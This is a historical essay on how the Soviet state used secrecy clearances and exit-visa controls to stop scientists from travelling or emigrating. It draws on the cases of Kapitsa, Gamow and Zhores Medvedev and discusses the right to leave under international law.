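# Travel bans and emigration refusals for Soviet scientists with secret clearances

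## Clearances, exit permission and the right to leave

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa from the state to go abroad, whether for a conference or for good, in addition to a passport and any visa the destination country required. Officials could refuse the exit visa, and one of the usual grounds was that the applicant had at some point had access to state secrets. Such a secrecy refusal could keep a person in the country for many years. Scientists and engineers were obvious candidates for refusal, since the state gave access to its secrets mainly to managers and skilled technical staff.

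Irma Brailovsky, a computer scientist, was 32 when she and her husband Victor, a cyberneticist, applied to leave in 1972. Four years later the authorities gave Victor permission to go to Israel but refused Irma. According to Carr's *Soviets Urged to Shorten Life of State Secrets*, their reason was that "she had been able during her work to listen and hear something secret." This is a very weak claim, since it says she had been within earshot of secrets but not that she had worked on any. In 1980 a court convicted Victor of defaming the Soviet state and sentenced him to internal exile. The couple got out only in 1987, fifteen years after applying. The Los Angeles Times reported Victor's release that year in *Soviets OK Emigration of Begun, Others* (1987).

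### The exit visa

In *The Soviet Union and Human Rights Legislation* (1981), Van den Berg and Simons, two lawyers at the University of Leiden, found that a statute of September 1970 left decisions on emigration to the Interior Ministry and its local offices "in the established procedure". Neither the statute nor any other published Soviet law explained how to apply or what counted as a reason to refuse. OVIR, the ministry's visa and registration office, took the applications and announced the decisions, often only orally and with a vague reason or none. Applicants could not appeal, but they could apply again after six months.

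Altshuler (1996) goes further in *Human Rights and State Secrecy*, writing that for decades there was no law at all on leaving the country. The two accounts are consistent if "law" means an act of parliament, because the 1970 statute was a government decree and parliament did not pass its first law on exit until May 1991. The lack of such a law allowed Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, to state in 1973 that the country had "no law restricting the emigration of its citizens" if the departure was justified, apart from limits on people connected with national security. He did not specify who decided which departures were justified or which people were connected with national security.

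Emigration was a privilege, as Zborovsky describes it in *Who Were the Refuseniks?*, and the state granted it mostly to Jews, Volga Germans and Armenians. A refusenik was a person, usually Jewish, whose application the authorities had turned down. Zborovsky thinks there were probably never more than 12,000 of them. Without published criteria, the number of emigrants could vary widely from year to year. Van den Berg and Simons count 36,400 Jewish emigrants in 1973, 14,200 in 1976 and 51,000 in 1979, while the Los Angeles Times gives 945 for 1986. Some of that variation will reflect how many people applied, but this can't explain the 1986 figure, because about 11,000 refuseniks were still waiting in 1987.

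Leaving without permission was a serious crime. Article 64 of the Russian republic's criminal code treated flight abroad, or refusal to return, as treason. The penalty was ten to fifteen years' imprisonment or death, according to a summary by DIRB, a research office of Canada's refugee board. Article 83 separately covered illegal border crossing.

### Clearance, and why so many people had it

Permission to work with secret material, called *dopusk* in Russian, came in grades. Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* gives the fullest account, based on the orders and instructions of the KGB, the state security service. Secret papers and projects carried the stamp "secret", "top secret" or "of special importance". Clearance form No. 3 gave access to secret items, form No. 2 to top-secret ones and form No. 1 to those of special importance. In 1965 the government added form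 No. 4, the only grade that did not need the KGB's approval.

Each institute or factory drew up a list of posts that required form 1 or form 2 clearance, agreed the list with the KGB, and could not hire anyone for those posts without it. The candidate filled in a questionnaire, wrote an autobiography and listed close relatives. The papers went to the First Department, the workplace's secrecy office, and then to the KGB. Officers searched KGB and police files, going back five years for forms 1 and 2 and one year for form 3. If the candidate or a relative had made business trips abroad, or knew people in capitalist countries, the foreign intelligence directorate also searched its files. The KGB collected references from work and from home, and used informers. When it refused clearance, the employer had to conceal this and invent another reason for rejecting the candidate.

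Everyone who received a clearance of any grade signed a pledge of secrecy. From 1948, the rules forbade cleared people any contact with foreigners outside their official duties, which for a scientist would seem to rule out even a private letter to a colleague abroad. By 1972 the rules contained 14 obligations and 16 prohibitions.

In Lezina's reading, the clearance system tested loyalty at least as much as it protected secrets, and the grounds for denying clearance support this. The 1972 instruction barred, among others, people convicted of grave crimes against the state, former emigrants and their families, and anyone who kept in touch with relatives in a capitalist country, though officials could make exceptions for these groups. It also barred anyone the KGB considered undesirable, without requiring any other grounds. In 1987 the government added people whose close relatives had applied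 to live abroad. People who already had clearance could lose it for the same reason, so one family member's application to emigrate could damage the career of another who had no wish to leave.

The secrecy system also covered a very large number of workplaces. First Departments existed in ministries, universities and defence plants, as well as in bakeries, dairies, meat plants and sewing factories. Around 80 per cent of state industry did some work for defence. The official list of what counted as a state secret grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980, and from 1959 the list was itself secret. Boris Altshuler told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Passport Denied*, that in Russia in the 1990s, where the position was similar, applicants could find out whether they knew a secret only by reading the list, which would itself make them bearers of a secret.

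By the mid-1980s the KGB was running up to 2.5 million clearance checks a year. Clearances were common even in Lithuania, which had no facilities in the most sensitive categories. At one Vilnius institute for radio-measurement devices, 891 of 1,997 employees had KGB-approved clearance in 1987 (4 on form 1, 243 on form 2 and 644 on form 3). The Nuklon microchip plant in Šiauliai made no secret products, yet 30 per cent of its staff had clearance in 1986. People had reasons to accept clearance, since the posts were good and access brought pay supplements, better supplies and better holiday homes.

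In February 1988 the KGB's economic directorate concluded that more than 70 per cent of specialists with form 1 or 2 clearance had not come into contact with any state secret. The figure comes from a review of experts who travelled abroad, so it may not hold for everyone with those clearances; people deep in weapons work presumably travelled less. A check of card files in the Ulyanovsk region the same month found that 26 per cent of the people listed had nothing to do with secret work of any kind. The KGB had no motive to exaggerate these figures. A clearance on paper, which applicants for exit visas often had, was therefore poor evidence that a person knew any secrets.

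### A trip and a departure

The state controlled both temporary travel abroad and emigration, which are easily confused because both required an exit visa. Temporary travel was for a conference, a work assignment or a visit to relatives, after which the traveller was supposed to come home.

Different bodies handled them. Under a KGB instruction of 1970, officers checked every candidate for travel and wrote an opinion. If the journey was on official business, the opinion went to a foreign travel commission of the Communist Party. If it was private, it went to the Interior Ministry, the ministry that also ruled on emigration. A physicist with an invitation to a congress and a physicist with an invitation from an aunt in Haifa were dealing with separate bureaucracies, although the same KGB files stood behind both. (What the second physicist had to assemble in order to apply is a story of its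 own.)

People who knew secrets could sometimes travel abroad. In Ukraine in 1986, according to figures Lezina found in the KGB's archive, 2,822 people went on business trips to capitalist and developing countries, and 188 of them were "informed of secrets". The KGB counted 421 refusals that year, of which 103 were because of secrets and 318, about three times as many, were because of compromising information about the person. More people who knew secrets went abroad than were refused because of secrecy, though these figures cover only one republic in one year.

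Travel bans also affected more people than emigration refusals, at least by the time anyone published totals. Altshuler reports that in February 1994 the former head of the Russian visa service put the number of secrecy refuseniks in Russia at about 6,000, of whom 180 had reapplied to emigrate and the rest wanted to make a temporary trip. The following year, a campaigner's estimate in The Christian Science Monitor was fewer than 300 would-be emigrants and as many as 8,000 people seeking temporary trips. By then most people who wanted to emigrate had been free to try for several years, so the proportions may have been different in 1980. Still, travel bans were probably always more common, although the refuseniks waiting to go to Israel are better known.

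### Three reasons to hold a specialist

There are at least three reasons a state might stop a scientist from leaving, and Soviet officials seldom had to explain which one they had in mind.

The authorities justified refusals by saying that the person would tell a foreign government what he or she knew. If that was really the worry, they should have refused only people who had seen something worth knowing, and only until the information went out of date. They should also have restricted short trips as strictly as emigration, since a short trip is long enough to pass on a secret.

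A separate fear was that someone sent abroad on a trip would defect, becoming what Soviet usage called a non-returner. This fear makes no sense as a reason to refuse emigration, because an emigrant has already announced that he is leaving. It depended on a person's loyalty and on who was waiting at home, and hardly at all on what the person knew. The 1970 orders on travel required KGB officers to pay special attention to people who knew state secrets and to those who had foreign contacts, received letters from abroad or had tried to leave before. The 318 Ukrainian refusals seem closer to fear of defection, though "compromising data" is a broad category and may have covered many people whom nobody expected to defect.

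The state also had a motive to keep skilled people, because it had paid for their training and wanted their work. A government with this motive would hold a brilliant mathematician who had never seen a classified page but let a typist with top-secret clearance go. It would have little objection to a fortnight abroad if it was sure the traveller would return. Waiting would not help an applicant much before retirement. An observer quoted by Van den Berg and Simons listed the possible loss of "invaluable scientists and technicians" among Soviet worries about Jewish emigration, then added in brackets that some of them might have classified information. Zborovsky notes that refusals appeared when applicants became younger, more urban and better educated, which fits this motive, though she is cautious about the connection. Scholars have also suggested that Moscow wanted to discourage other minorities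 from applying or to look firm towards the United States, and neither aim relates to what a particular engineer knew or could do.

All of these are reasons to refuse a missile designer, so we can't infer the motive from his refusal. The motive is easier to infer when only some of the reasons apply, as with a scientist whose secrets were twenty years old, a star with no clearance, or a pensioner. In the history that follows, which begins with two physicists in the 1930s, we consider which reason was at work.

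### The right to leave

The right to leave in international law predates most of the refusals. Article 13 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948, gives everyone the right "to leave any country, including his own" and to return. Soviet dissidents knew the text well. The underground bulletin *A Chronicle of Current Events* printed it directly above the treason article of the criminal code in "Sentenced for 'Betraying the Motherland', 1968" (October 1968), and left readers to compare the two.

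Unlike the Declaration, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a treaty. The Soviet Union ratified it, and it came into force on 23 March 1976. Article 12 repeats the freedom to leave but allows a state to restrict it if the restriction is provided by law, is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others, and is consistent with the other rights in the Covenant. A restriction must meet all three conditions, so a state cannot justify one merely by citing national security.

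Soviet jurists argued that the Covenant created duties between states and gave individuals nothing they could claim, so a refused applicant could not invoke it before an OVIR inspector. Van den Berg and Simons point out that the state was still bound by it. They conclude that one could argue the Soviet restrictions did not in theory breach the Covenant, but that the obstacles, the absence of any remedy and the arbitrary decisions meant that in practice the Soviet Union did not secure the right to leave.

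*General Comment No. 27* (1999), issued by the UN Human Rights Committee, which supervises the Covenant, explains what "necessary" requires. It says that the freedom to leave covers travel as well as permanent emigration, so both Soviet controls fall under it. A restriction must rest on precise criteria, serve its purpose, and be the least intrusive means of doing so. The comment says that preventing people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets fails this test. It is an interpretation published eight years after the Soviet Union ceased to exist, so it would be unfair to treat it as a rule that officials in 1976 knowingly broke. But the text the Soviet Union ratified already required restrictions to be provided by law and necessary, and a refusal under unpublished criteria is hard to reconcile with the first requirement, even if it was necessary.

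The word "merely" leaves room for some refusals. A government may have a case under article 12 if it can show what a particular person knows, why it still matters and why no milder restriction would be enough. The exception is much narrower for the other motives. Fear of defection qualifies only because of what the defector might disclose, and the wish to keep a good engineer is not a permitted ground. A state that wanted to keep its engineers therefore had a reason to describe them as holders of secrets, and because clearances were so widespread, it could usually find documents to support that description.

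## Gamow's departure and Kapitsa's detention in the 1930s

In the 1920s the Soviet government wanted its scientists to travel. War and civil war had cut Russian laboratories off from the rest of Europe, and in 1921 several senior scientists went west to renew contacts and buy journals and equipment. The physicist Abram Ioffe, one of this group, took his pupil Pyotr Kapitsa (Kapitza in most English accounts), who had recently lost his wife and children in an epidemic. Josephson writes in *Kapitsa (or Kapitza), Petr Leonidovich* that other countries refused Kapitsa a visa because he was a citizen of the new revolutionary state, before Ioffe got him one for England.

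Kapitsa stayed in Cambridge for thirteen years. Other young Soviet physicists came for shorter periods, some with Rockefeller Foundation money. They included Lev Landau, a future Nobel laureate, and Yuli Khariton, who later ran the Soviet counterpart of Los Alamos. According to Kozhevnikov's *Piotr Kapitza and Stalin's government* (1991), scientific contacts with Europe were fairly good for a few years from 1927, but officials then made long trips abroad almost impossible, and by 1938 the contacts had ended completely.

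### The laws of 1929 and 1934

The first of the two laws dealt with people already abroad. On 21 November 1929 the presidium of the Central Executive Committee, the Soviet legislature, issued a decree against officials who had gone over to the enemy camp and refused to come home. Under the decree, which applied retroactively, the state outlawed non-returners, confiscated their property and could shoot them (Fradkin 2025, *Возвращение П.Л. Капицы в СССР*, "The Return of P. L. Kapitsa to the USSR"). *Soviet's Penalty* (1929), a press cable in the Sun (Auckland), describes the decree's targets as citizens employed in Soviet institutions abroad who refused an order to return.

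The Dominion's *Soviet's Iron Hand* (1929) carried a report, dated the day after the decree, that Besedovsky, a former counsellor at the Soviet legation in Paris, had been sentenced to death in absentia. He laughed at the sentence and promised to publish memoirs naming Soviet spies.

The treason law of 8 June 1934 was not limited to officials of Soviet institutions, a category that did not obviously include a physicist on a fellowship. It listed "escape or flight abroad" as treason, along with espionage and the betrayal of military secrets. The penalty was shooting and confiscation of property, or ten years' imprisonment if there were mitigating circumstances.

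The 1934 law, notorious for punishing fugitives' relatives, did so only if the fugitive was on active military service, according to the English text of the Central Executive Committee's *Counter-Revolution and High Treason* (1934). Adult relatives who had helped him or known of the plan faced five to ten years in prison. Other adults who lived with him or depended on him lost the vote and were exiled to remote parts of Siberia for five years, although they had done nothing. A cable from Riga in the Evening Star's *Russia's New Law* (1934) left out the military condition and reported that the nearest relatives of any fugitive would be banished "even if innocent". On paper, the innocent wife of a civilian physicist was safe. I doubt many physicists relied on that, especially as the cable was summarising a *Pravda* article that may have given Soviet readers the same impression.

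Party leaders had meanwhile taken control of permission for foreign travel. On 7 May 1934 the Politburo barred all ministries and organisations from sending anyone abroad without approval from a five-man commission, a forerunner of the party bodies that vetted official travel after Stalin's death. One member was Valery Mezhlauk, the head of state planning, who would soon deal extensively with Kapitsa.

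The border was also getting harder to reach. In *Behind the Iron Curtain*, Paavle describes 1927 regulations that restricted movement and residence near the border, and a 1935 regulation that made violations a crime.

### Gamow gets out

George Gamow made his name with a quantum theory of nuclear decay. The main source for his escape is his memoir, *My World Line*, published posthumously in 1970, so the more colourful details rest on his memory alone. According to the memoir, he came home in 1931 after several years in Göttingen, Copenhagen and Cambridge and found that the travel rules had changed. The authorities would not let him attend a congress on nuclear physics in Rome that autumn. He and his wife, Lyubov Vokhmintseva, also a physicist, then tried to leave without permission. In 1932 they set out from the Crimea in a kayak to cross the Black Sea to Turkey, but bad weather drove them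 back. They also failed to reach Norway from the Murmansk coast.

Gamow eventually left legally. In October 1933 the government sent him to the Solvay conference in Brussels, a small meeting of leading physicists. By his account, he lobbied Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of the government, until his wife got a passport as well. Paul Langevin, a French physicist whom Moscow regarded as a friend, had vouched that Gamow would return, which put Gamow in an awkward position when he decided to stay abroad. He recalled that Niels Bohr, who had helped arrange the invitation, told him he had to go back. Gamow felt free to stay only after Marie Curie had spoken to Langevin.

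Gamow applied to the Academy of Sciences for more time abroad rather than break openly with Moscow. He knew Kapitsa well, and *Correspondence between G A Gamow and P L Kapitza* (Frenkel', 1994) contains the letters they exchanged between 1929 and 1934. According to Kozhevnikov, Kapitsa advised him to ask only for a temporary extension, so that the authorities would slowly get used to his absence as people get used to a "chronic disease". The Academy gave Gamow one more year. In 1934 he moved to the United States to become a professor at George Washington University. The Academy expelled him in 1938, and he also lost his Soviet citizenship.

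### Kapitsa at Cambridge

Kapitsa himself had been living much as the advice described. The education ministry had authorised his stay in England in 1921, he kept his Soviet citizenship, and from 1926 he went home for a holiday almost every year.

By then Kapitsa was one of the most successful foreigners in British science. He worked under Ernest Rutherford at the Cavendish Laboratory, first on very strong magnetic fields and then on low temperatures, and became a fellow of Trinity College and, in 1929, of the Royal Society. Rutherford obtained a £15,000 grant from the Royal Society to build him a laboratory, according to Kommersant (2019). The Mond Laboratory opened on 3 February 1933, and in April 1934 Kapitsa began producing liquid helium there with a machine he had designed. He had planned a long programme of experiments with it.

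Soviet officials had wanted Kapitsa back for years. From the late 1920s the heads of industrial research made him attractive offers, and two leading Bolsheviks, Lev Kamenev and Nikolai Bukharin, approached him directly. Kapitsa agreed to return but gave no date. In 1929 he became a consultant to a new physics institute in Kharkov. He also took Soviet physicists into his laboratory, and Moscow accepted this arrangement for the time being.

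### September 1934

Fradkin has published five reports that the Leningrad branch of the NKVD, the secret police, sent to local party leaders that autumn. The reports and his commentary allow a fairly exact account.

Kapitsa and his second wife, Anna, reached Leningrad on 7 September. He attended a congress for the centenary of the chemist Mendeleev. On the 16th he left for Kharkov, where he lectured and handed over drawings of his helium machine. The same day, officials meeting in the Kremlin under Valerian Kuibyshev, a senior member of the government, decided to forbid him to leave the country. Stalin heard of the proposal on the 20th and agreed to it on the 21st.

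Officials took longer to tell Kapitsa. On 21 September Georgy Pyatakov, a senior official in heavy industry, asked him to consider working in the Soviet Union. Kapitsa said it was too late, since he had a richly equipped laboratory in England and lived well. He avoided a second meeting, this time with Mezhlauk, by taking the train back to Leningrad. A telegram and a night-time telephone call brought him back to Moscow. On 26 September, after talking with him for three and a half hours, Mezhlauk told him that the government considered his departure "undesirable". Anna could leave and take the car they had brought from England. The chemist Nikolai Semenov, an old friend, told an informant that Kapitsa had received his exit visa a day or two before the decision.

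Stalin had supplied a legal basis of sorts in a coded message. He wrote that officials need not formally arrest Kapitsa but must hold him under "the well-known law on non-returners", in something like house arrest. The law did not fit the case, because Kapitsa was not an official at a Soviet institution abroad, had lived in England with permission and, above all, had returned. The Latin inscription for him at Trinity College, Cambridge, says he was kept in his homeland "dura sub lege", under a harsh law, which overstates the legal basis for his detention.

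Officials gave Kapitsa a different reason for his detention from the one in their records. The NKVD recorded the grounds given at the Kremlin meeting, which were that he had helped the British considerably by telling them about the state of Soviet science, had sold patents to British firms, including military ones, and had worked to their orders. Margaret Gardiner, a British visitor who had supper with him in Leningrad that autumn, recalled in New Left Review that officials had told him he was an important scientist and the Soviet Union needed him. They offered him a flat, a car, a country house and a first-class laboratory, but would not let him go back even to wind up his affairs.

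Kapitsa was furious and refused to work for some weeks. Two men sat between the outer doors of his mother's building and followed him whenever he went out, mostly to the opera. When Mezhlauk demanded a research plan, Kapitsa replied on 2 November that he could not rebuild his laboratory in a country so short of materials and trained assistants. He said he would instead study the physics of muscles in the laboratory of the physiologist Ivan Pavlov. Mezhlauk complained to Stalin that Kapitsa wanted to sabotage the decision, since the government had kept him to work on physics and not biology, which is the plainest statement I have found of the motive for detaining him.

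### Rutherford and the sale of the laboratory

In October 1934 Rutherford wrote to Ivan Maisky, the Soviet ambassador in London, and for half a year he said nothing in public, hoping to negotiate Kapitsa's release. British newspapers broke the story in April 1935. Mezhlauk then asked Kapitsa to announce in the Soviet press that he was staying for personal reasons, but Kapitsa refused. In August the theorist Paul Dirac and two Cambridge physiologists, Edgar Adrian and A. V. Hill, visited Moscow and pleaded for him without success. They returned with a list of what he would need to work there.

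By then Kapitsa had partly given in. In December 1934 he agreed to resume the research he had done at Cambridge, on condition that the government bought his equipment. Molotov signed the order for a new Institute of Physical Problems on 23 December, and the newspapers named him as its director in January.

The purchase went badly at first, perhaps because Moscow kept Kapitsa out of the negotiations and Rutherford still hoped to get him back. In October 1935 the authorities allowed Kapitsa to write to Rutherford officially, and a Soviet representative whom Rutherford trusted took over. That autumn the university agreed to send the first shipments, which included copies of the Mond Laboratory's main apparatus. Josephson gives the price as £30,000, twice the grant that had paid for the laboratory building.

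Anna and the children moved to Moscow in January 1936. Kapitsa resumed his experiments that autumn, after two years without any. He wrote to Mezhlauk that the government had behaved like a man who steals his neighbour's violin and then uses it to hammer nails into a wall. In 1937 he discovered that liquid helium flows without friction when cooled to within about 2.2 degrees of absolute zero, work for which he received the Nobel Prize in 1978. The state got what it wanted, though it is hard to see why it needed to be so brutal to him when he had been willing to help from Cambridge and had offered to train Soviet physicists there.

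### Did Gamow's departure cause it?

Kapitsa is often said to have been detained because Gamow failed to return, and Kapitsa himself believed something similar. In September 1935 Dirac memorised a short memorandum for Rutherford because he was afraid the authorities would confiscate a letter. It listed three reasons for the detention: an unfounded report from Cambridge that Kapitsa was doing war work, the value of his abilities in a war, and a letter from Gamow to Molotov asking for the same standing as Kapitsa as a condition of going home.

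If Gamow had mentioned Kapitsa in his applications, it would have irritated the officials who read them, since it would have shown one privileged expatriate encouraging another. Kozhevnikov looked for evidence that he did and found none, though Gamow may still have done so. The timing suggests a possible connection between the two cases, because if Gamow's extra year ran from the Solvay conference, it was about to expire when the Kremlin meeting took place.

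The police reports that Fradkin published do not mention Gamow. I would not read much into the omission, because the Leningrad officers were poorly informed. Their first report misspelt Kapitsa's name and said he had graduated from the wrong institution. However, that report does give the grounds for the decision, and Gamow's conduct is not among them. Gamow is also absent from a brief recollection by Nikita Khrushchev, quoted by Kozhevnikov, in which Stalin complains that Kapitsa is no patriot.

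Another theory is that the detention was almost accidental. Semenov suspected Pyatakov and Yakov Fishman, a chemical weapons official who had taken an interest in Kapitsa at the Mendeleev congress. Fradkin thinks the theory deserves discussion because nobody has found a document showing that the government planned the detention before Kapitsa arrived.

Kozhevnikov puts more weight on the general closing of the country, and I think he is right. The Politburo had taken control of foreign travel four months earlier. In September 1936 the Academy wrote to Vladimir Ipatiev, a chemist who had been abroad since 1930, warning him that the nation would draw its own conclusions if he did not return as soon as possible. If Kapitsa had stayed in England in 1934, he would probably have received a similar letter within a year or two.

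Gamow's departure may well have contributed to Kapitsa's detention. It would have made officials less willing to believe that a physicist who went to Cambridge would come back, and Stalin's reference to non-returners is consistent with that. But the evidence does not establish it as the cause. The attempts to bring Kapitsa home began years before Gamow left, and the link between the two cases rests on Kapitsa's own explanation and on the dates. Gamow had warned Kapitsa not to go to the Soviet Union in 1934. When he heard of the detention, he wrote to Bohr that Kapitsa had been playing a "dangerous game" and had "just missed it".

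### A scientist without secrets

Kapitsa held no Soviet secrets of the kind later used to justify refusals. He had left in 1921 and done his research in Cambridge, and nothing suggests that he worked on a secret Soviet project before 1934. The NKVD did, however, suspect him of collecting secrets. In its first report, it complained of his "excessive interest" in defence research and claimed that a physicist back from the Far East had told him about railways, border fortifications and aircraft factories there.

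The government's behaviour suggests that it did not seriously suspect Kapitsa of spying. It let his wife return to Cambridge, where she could have repeated anything he had told her. He wrote her more than a hundred letters, which the police read, and in October 1934 he was preparing technical drawings to send to his old laboratory. Three months after deciding to hold him, the government made him director of a new institute and set aside foreign currency to equip it.

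Fear that Kapitsa would not return better explains his detention, but it is hard to separate from the wish to keep his skills. He had told Pyatakov that he did not intend to move back to the Soviet Union, and officials objected because they wanted his work. His detention, which became the model case of a Soviet scientist held at home, therefore began as a way to keep an able man, and at this stage officials did not need to cite a security clearance to justify it.

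### Dismissal in 1946 and the first trips abroad

Kapitsa later did secret work. During the war he ran the state's oxygen industry, and in 1945 he joined the committee in charge of the atomic bomb project, under Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police. The two men quarrelled, and in October and November Kapitsa wrote to Stalin to complain about Beria and ask to leave the project. Stalin released him in December, and in 1946 Kapitsa lost control of both the oxygen industry and his own institute.

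The Institute for Physical Problems' *Pyotr Leonidovich Kapitza* states that Kapitsa refused to develop nuclear weapons under Beria, and some admirers have turned this into a refusal to build the bomb at all. Kozhevnikov doubts it. The November letter contains proposals for making the bomb faster and more cheaply, and in it Kapitsa objected that he felt responsible for the project while having "no power to do things my way". The letter reads more like a failed bid for authority. He spent about the next eight years working in a small laboratory he had set up at his country house, and became director of the institute again in January 1955.

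Kapitsa's travel ban lasted another decade, and its later years are harder to explain than its beginning. He now knew something about the bomb project, so the state could have cited secrecy with some justification, although his information was soon out of date. Officials may equally have kept the ban because he was out of political favour, or because they remembered how much he had wanted to leave. He still campaigned in the 1950s for other scientists to attend conferences abroad.

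Writers date Kapitsa's first trip abroad after his detention to either 1965 or 1966, but he travelled in both years. In 1965 he went to Copenhagen to receive the Niels Bohr Gold Medal. In May 1966 he returned to Cambridge for the first time in nearly 32 years to collect the Rutherford Medal, and the discussion club he had founded there in the 1920s met one last time to hear him and Dirac speak.

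## Foreign travel for cleared scientists, 1945 to 1970

Stalin settled Kapitsa's case himself, in a coded message. The atomic and missile programmes employed far too many people for him to decide each case, and from 1947 the government applied general rules to anyone with access to secrets.

### The rules of 1947

On 9 June 1947, while the Soviet Union was preparing for its first atomic test, the government issued a new decree on state secrets. According to Lezina, it set severe penalties for officials who disclosed secret information by accident or through negligence, in cases that did not amount to treason or espionage. The government also lengthened the list of state secrets and gave itself the power to add almost anything to it. On 25 June the Politburo passed a resolution on leaving and entering the country, and a ban on private contact with foreigners followed in March 1948.

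In *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period*, Bukharin and Karpyuk write that secrecy spread into every branch of research. This secrecy and the country's growing isolation provoked hidden opposition among scientists.

The controls began in the nuclear industry and spread to other defence industries. Nuclear plants got deputy directors for secrecy in 1947, missile factories in 1955 and all other defence plants in 1963. The deputies were usually state security officers working under civilian cover. From 1960, everyone employed at an "especially important" facility needed KGB-approved clearance, including people who never saw a secret document.

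For most cleared scientists, the question of attending a conference abroad probably never came up. Tikhonov (2026), in *Академия наук СССР и советская научная дипломатия 1950-х* ("The USSR Academy of Sciences and Soviet Scientific Diplomacy of the 1950s"), describes the Academy as a shop window with many secret institutes behind it, whose work nobody could mention. A physicist in one of them could publish little, so few organisers abroad would have known to invite him. Even Kapitsa, who was famous abroad, had to wait until 1965 to travel.

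### More trips after Stalin

Stalin's death in 1953 changed the government's attitude to foreign contacts. Soviet leaders were beginning to recognise how far the country's technology lagged behind the West, as Samarin (2024) notes in *Scientific policy of the USSR in the 1950s–early 1980s*, and they also saw that science was good publicity. In December 1955 Kapitsa wrote to Nikita Khrushchev, the new Soviet leader, that the level of a country's leading science affected its international influence.

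Academy staff made five times as many trips abroad in 1956 as in 1954. About 1,600 of them travelled in 1959 and about 4,200 in 1970. In July 1960 three physicists from Dubna, the Soviet bloc's joint nuclear research centre, began a six-month stay at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. They were CERN's first long-term visitors from behind the Iron Curtain. Two were theorists, and the third helped run an accelerator.

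The party kept tight control as the numbers grew. In 1955 its Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, ruled that the Central Committee would consider every delegation individually. For the next two years the Presidium usually approved the Academy's trips itself. When there were too many, it left them to the Secretariat, the committee below it.

### How to get to a conference

The rules for issuing a foreign passport were a state secret. Zhores Medvedev, a biochemist who studied ageing, worked them out from his own refusals and his colleagues' experiences. The New York Review of Books summarised his findings in 1971. Tikhonov's account, based on party archives, agrees with Medvedev's on the main steps.

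A trip began with an invitation from the foreign organisers or a place on an official delegation, and the scientist's institute had to support the trip. From February 1959 each Academy institute had a commission on foreign contacts. The director or a deputy chaired it, and its members were a few leading scientists, the scientific secretary, and one representative each from the Party and the trade union.

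The applicant then put together an "exit dossier". He filled in questionnaires about his whole life, his extended family and his itinerary, and enclosed his marriage certificate and his children's birth certificates. He also needed a medical report and a character reference vouching for his political maturity and moral stability. All his superiors had to endorse the reference in triplicate. The local Party bureau then had to approve it at a meeting, and so did the district bureau above it.

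From there the dossier went to the Central Committee in Moscow. The department responsible for the applicant's field, which for Medvedev was Science and Higher Education, had to approve it first. It then needed approval from the Commission on Foreign Travel, which asked the KGB to check the applicant.

In 1934 the Politburo gave five men the job of vetting foreign travellers. A bureau attached to the government did this for a time in the late 1940s, but by 1953 the Central Committee's commission had taken over. It vetted musicians and building workers as well as scientists. In 1956 its chairman, Alexander Panyushkin, asked for fifteen more staff, and in 1957 it reviewed 95,991 applications, or more than 300 a working day. At that rate it can't have studied many dossiers closely, and it presumably relied on the signatures below and on what the KGB sent back.

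If the commission agreed, the Foreign Ministry prepared a passport. Just before collecting it, the traveller went to the Central Committee for a talk on how to behave abroad. The film director Georgy Daneliya recalled that before a trip to Mexico, an official kept him back after this talk to warn him that women might try to compromise him because he was Georgian. A trip could still be stopped at this stage. While waiting in a Moscow office, Medvedev saw officials refuse a professor his papers the day before he was due to leave for a conference. The man nearly collapsed, and the officials laughed once he had gone. Anyone who did travel had to repeat the entire procedure for the next trip.

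Scientists usually travelled in delegations and had reason to be careful around their companions. According to Martin's *Roy and Zhores Medvedev* (2023), a biography of the biochemist and his twin brother, permission to travel often depended on a promise to inform the KGB about fellow travellers or foreign colleagues.

Scientists who travelled abroad had to write a report for the authorities when they returned. In the 1960s the state committee for cultural relations complained to the Central Committee that many never did. The state committee also objected that scientists said too little at meetings and took no interest in how foreign factories worked, and it criticised the Academy's staff most often. A 1943 order had required Academy scientists abroad to help the intelligence services, though Tikhonov finds it hard to say how much they did. In 1964 the Academy offered to brief its travellers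 more thoroughly and give them propaganda tasks. In return it asked for a simpler travel procedure, because its scientists were arriving late at meetings or missing them.

### Medvedev's refused trips

Medvedev worked at a medical research institute in Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. He had written a history of Trofim Lysenko, the agronomist whose campaign against genetics Stalin had supported. It was circulating in samizdat, typed copies that readers passed around to avoid the censor, and officials knew about it.

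Medvedev was invited to spend a year from January 1966 in the Baltimore laboratory of Bernard Strehler, a prominent specialist in ageing. His institute was pleased, and after some months the Academy asked for his dossier. Then a senior official offered him a chance to "co-operate" with the KGB. The official said that American intelligence would take an interest in the author of such a book, and that Medvedev should not discourage it. Medvedev agreed to report any conversation with people who were not scientists. The official next asked for his written opinion of the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, which Medvedev avoided giving. At a later meeting the official asked for a list of friends and relatives who might interest the CIA, with details of any state or military secrets they held, and Medvedev gave up the trip.

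This is the most revealing of his cases, because the KGB knew what he had written and still seems to have been willing to send him to America for most of a year, as long as he informed on other people. Medvedev is our only source for what happened at these meetings, but his account is consistent with the bargain that Martin describes as common.

In July 1966 he was supposed to chair a symposium at a congress in Vienna. The authorities told him the Soviet delegation was complete. When he asked the organisers for a personal invitation, he learned that the Academy of Medical Sciences had already declined one on his behalf, saying he was "extremely busy with a number of projects".

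Medvedev lost the most from the third refusal. The Ciba Foundation had chosen him to give its annual lecture on ageing, in Sheffield on 6 September 1966. This time the Academy of Medical Sciences supported him. He appealed to the Ministry of Health and then to the Central Committee, where an official promised to arrange the visit but did nothing. Another official told him that the invitation was "too great an honor". Two Soviet academicians who advised the foundation warned, without success, that the affair would damage scientific contacts. The institute's secrecy office reprimanded him and demanded a written explanation. Medvedev spent the day of the lecture sorting potatoes on a state farm, because it was his laboratory's turn to help with the harvest, and Strehler read the lecture in his place.

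In these accounts, no official told Medvedev that he knew a secret or that he was barred from travelling. Russians called a person barred in this way *nevyezdnoi*, roughly "not allowed out", but no office issued a notice to that effect. He found out gradually, as each trip failed for a different, fairly trivial reason. He had no decision to appeal against and could not tell whether the next application would be a waste of time. The method also made him look unreliable abroad, since foreign organisers heard only that he was too busy.

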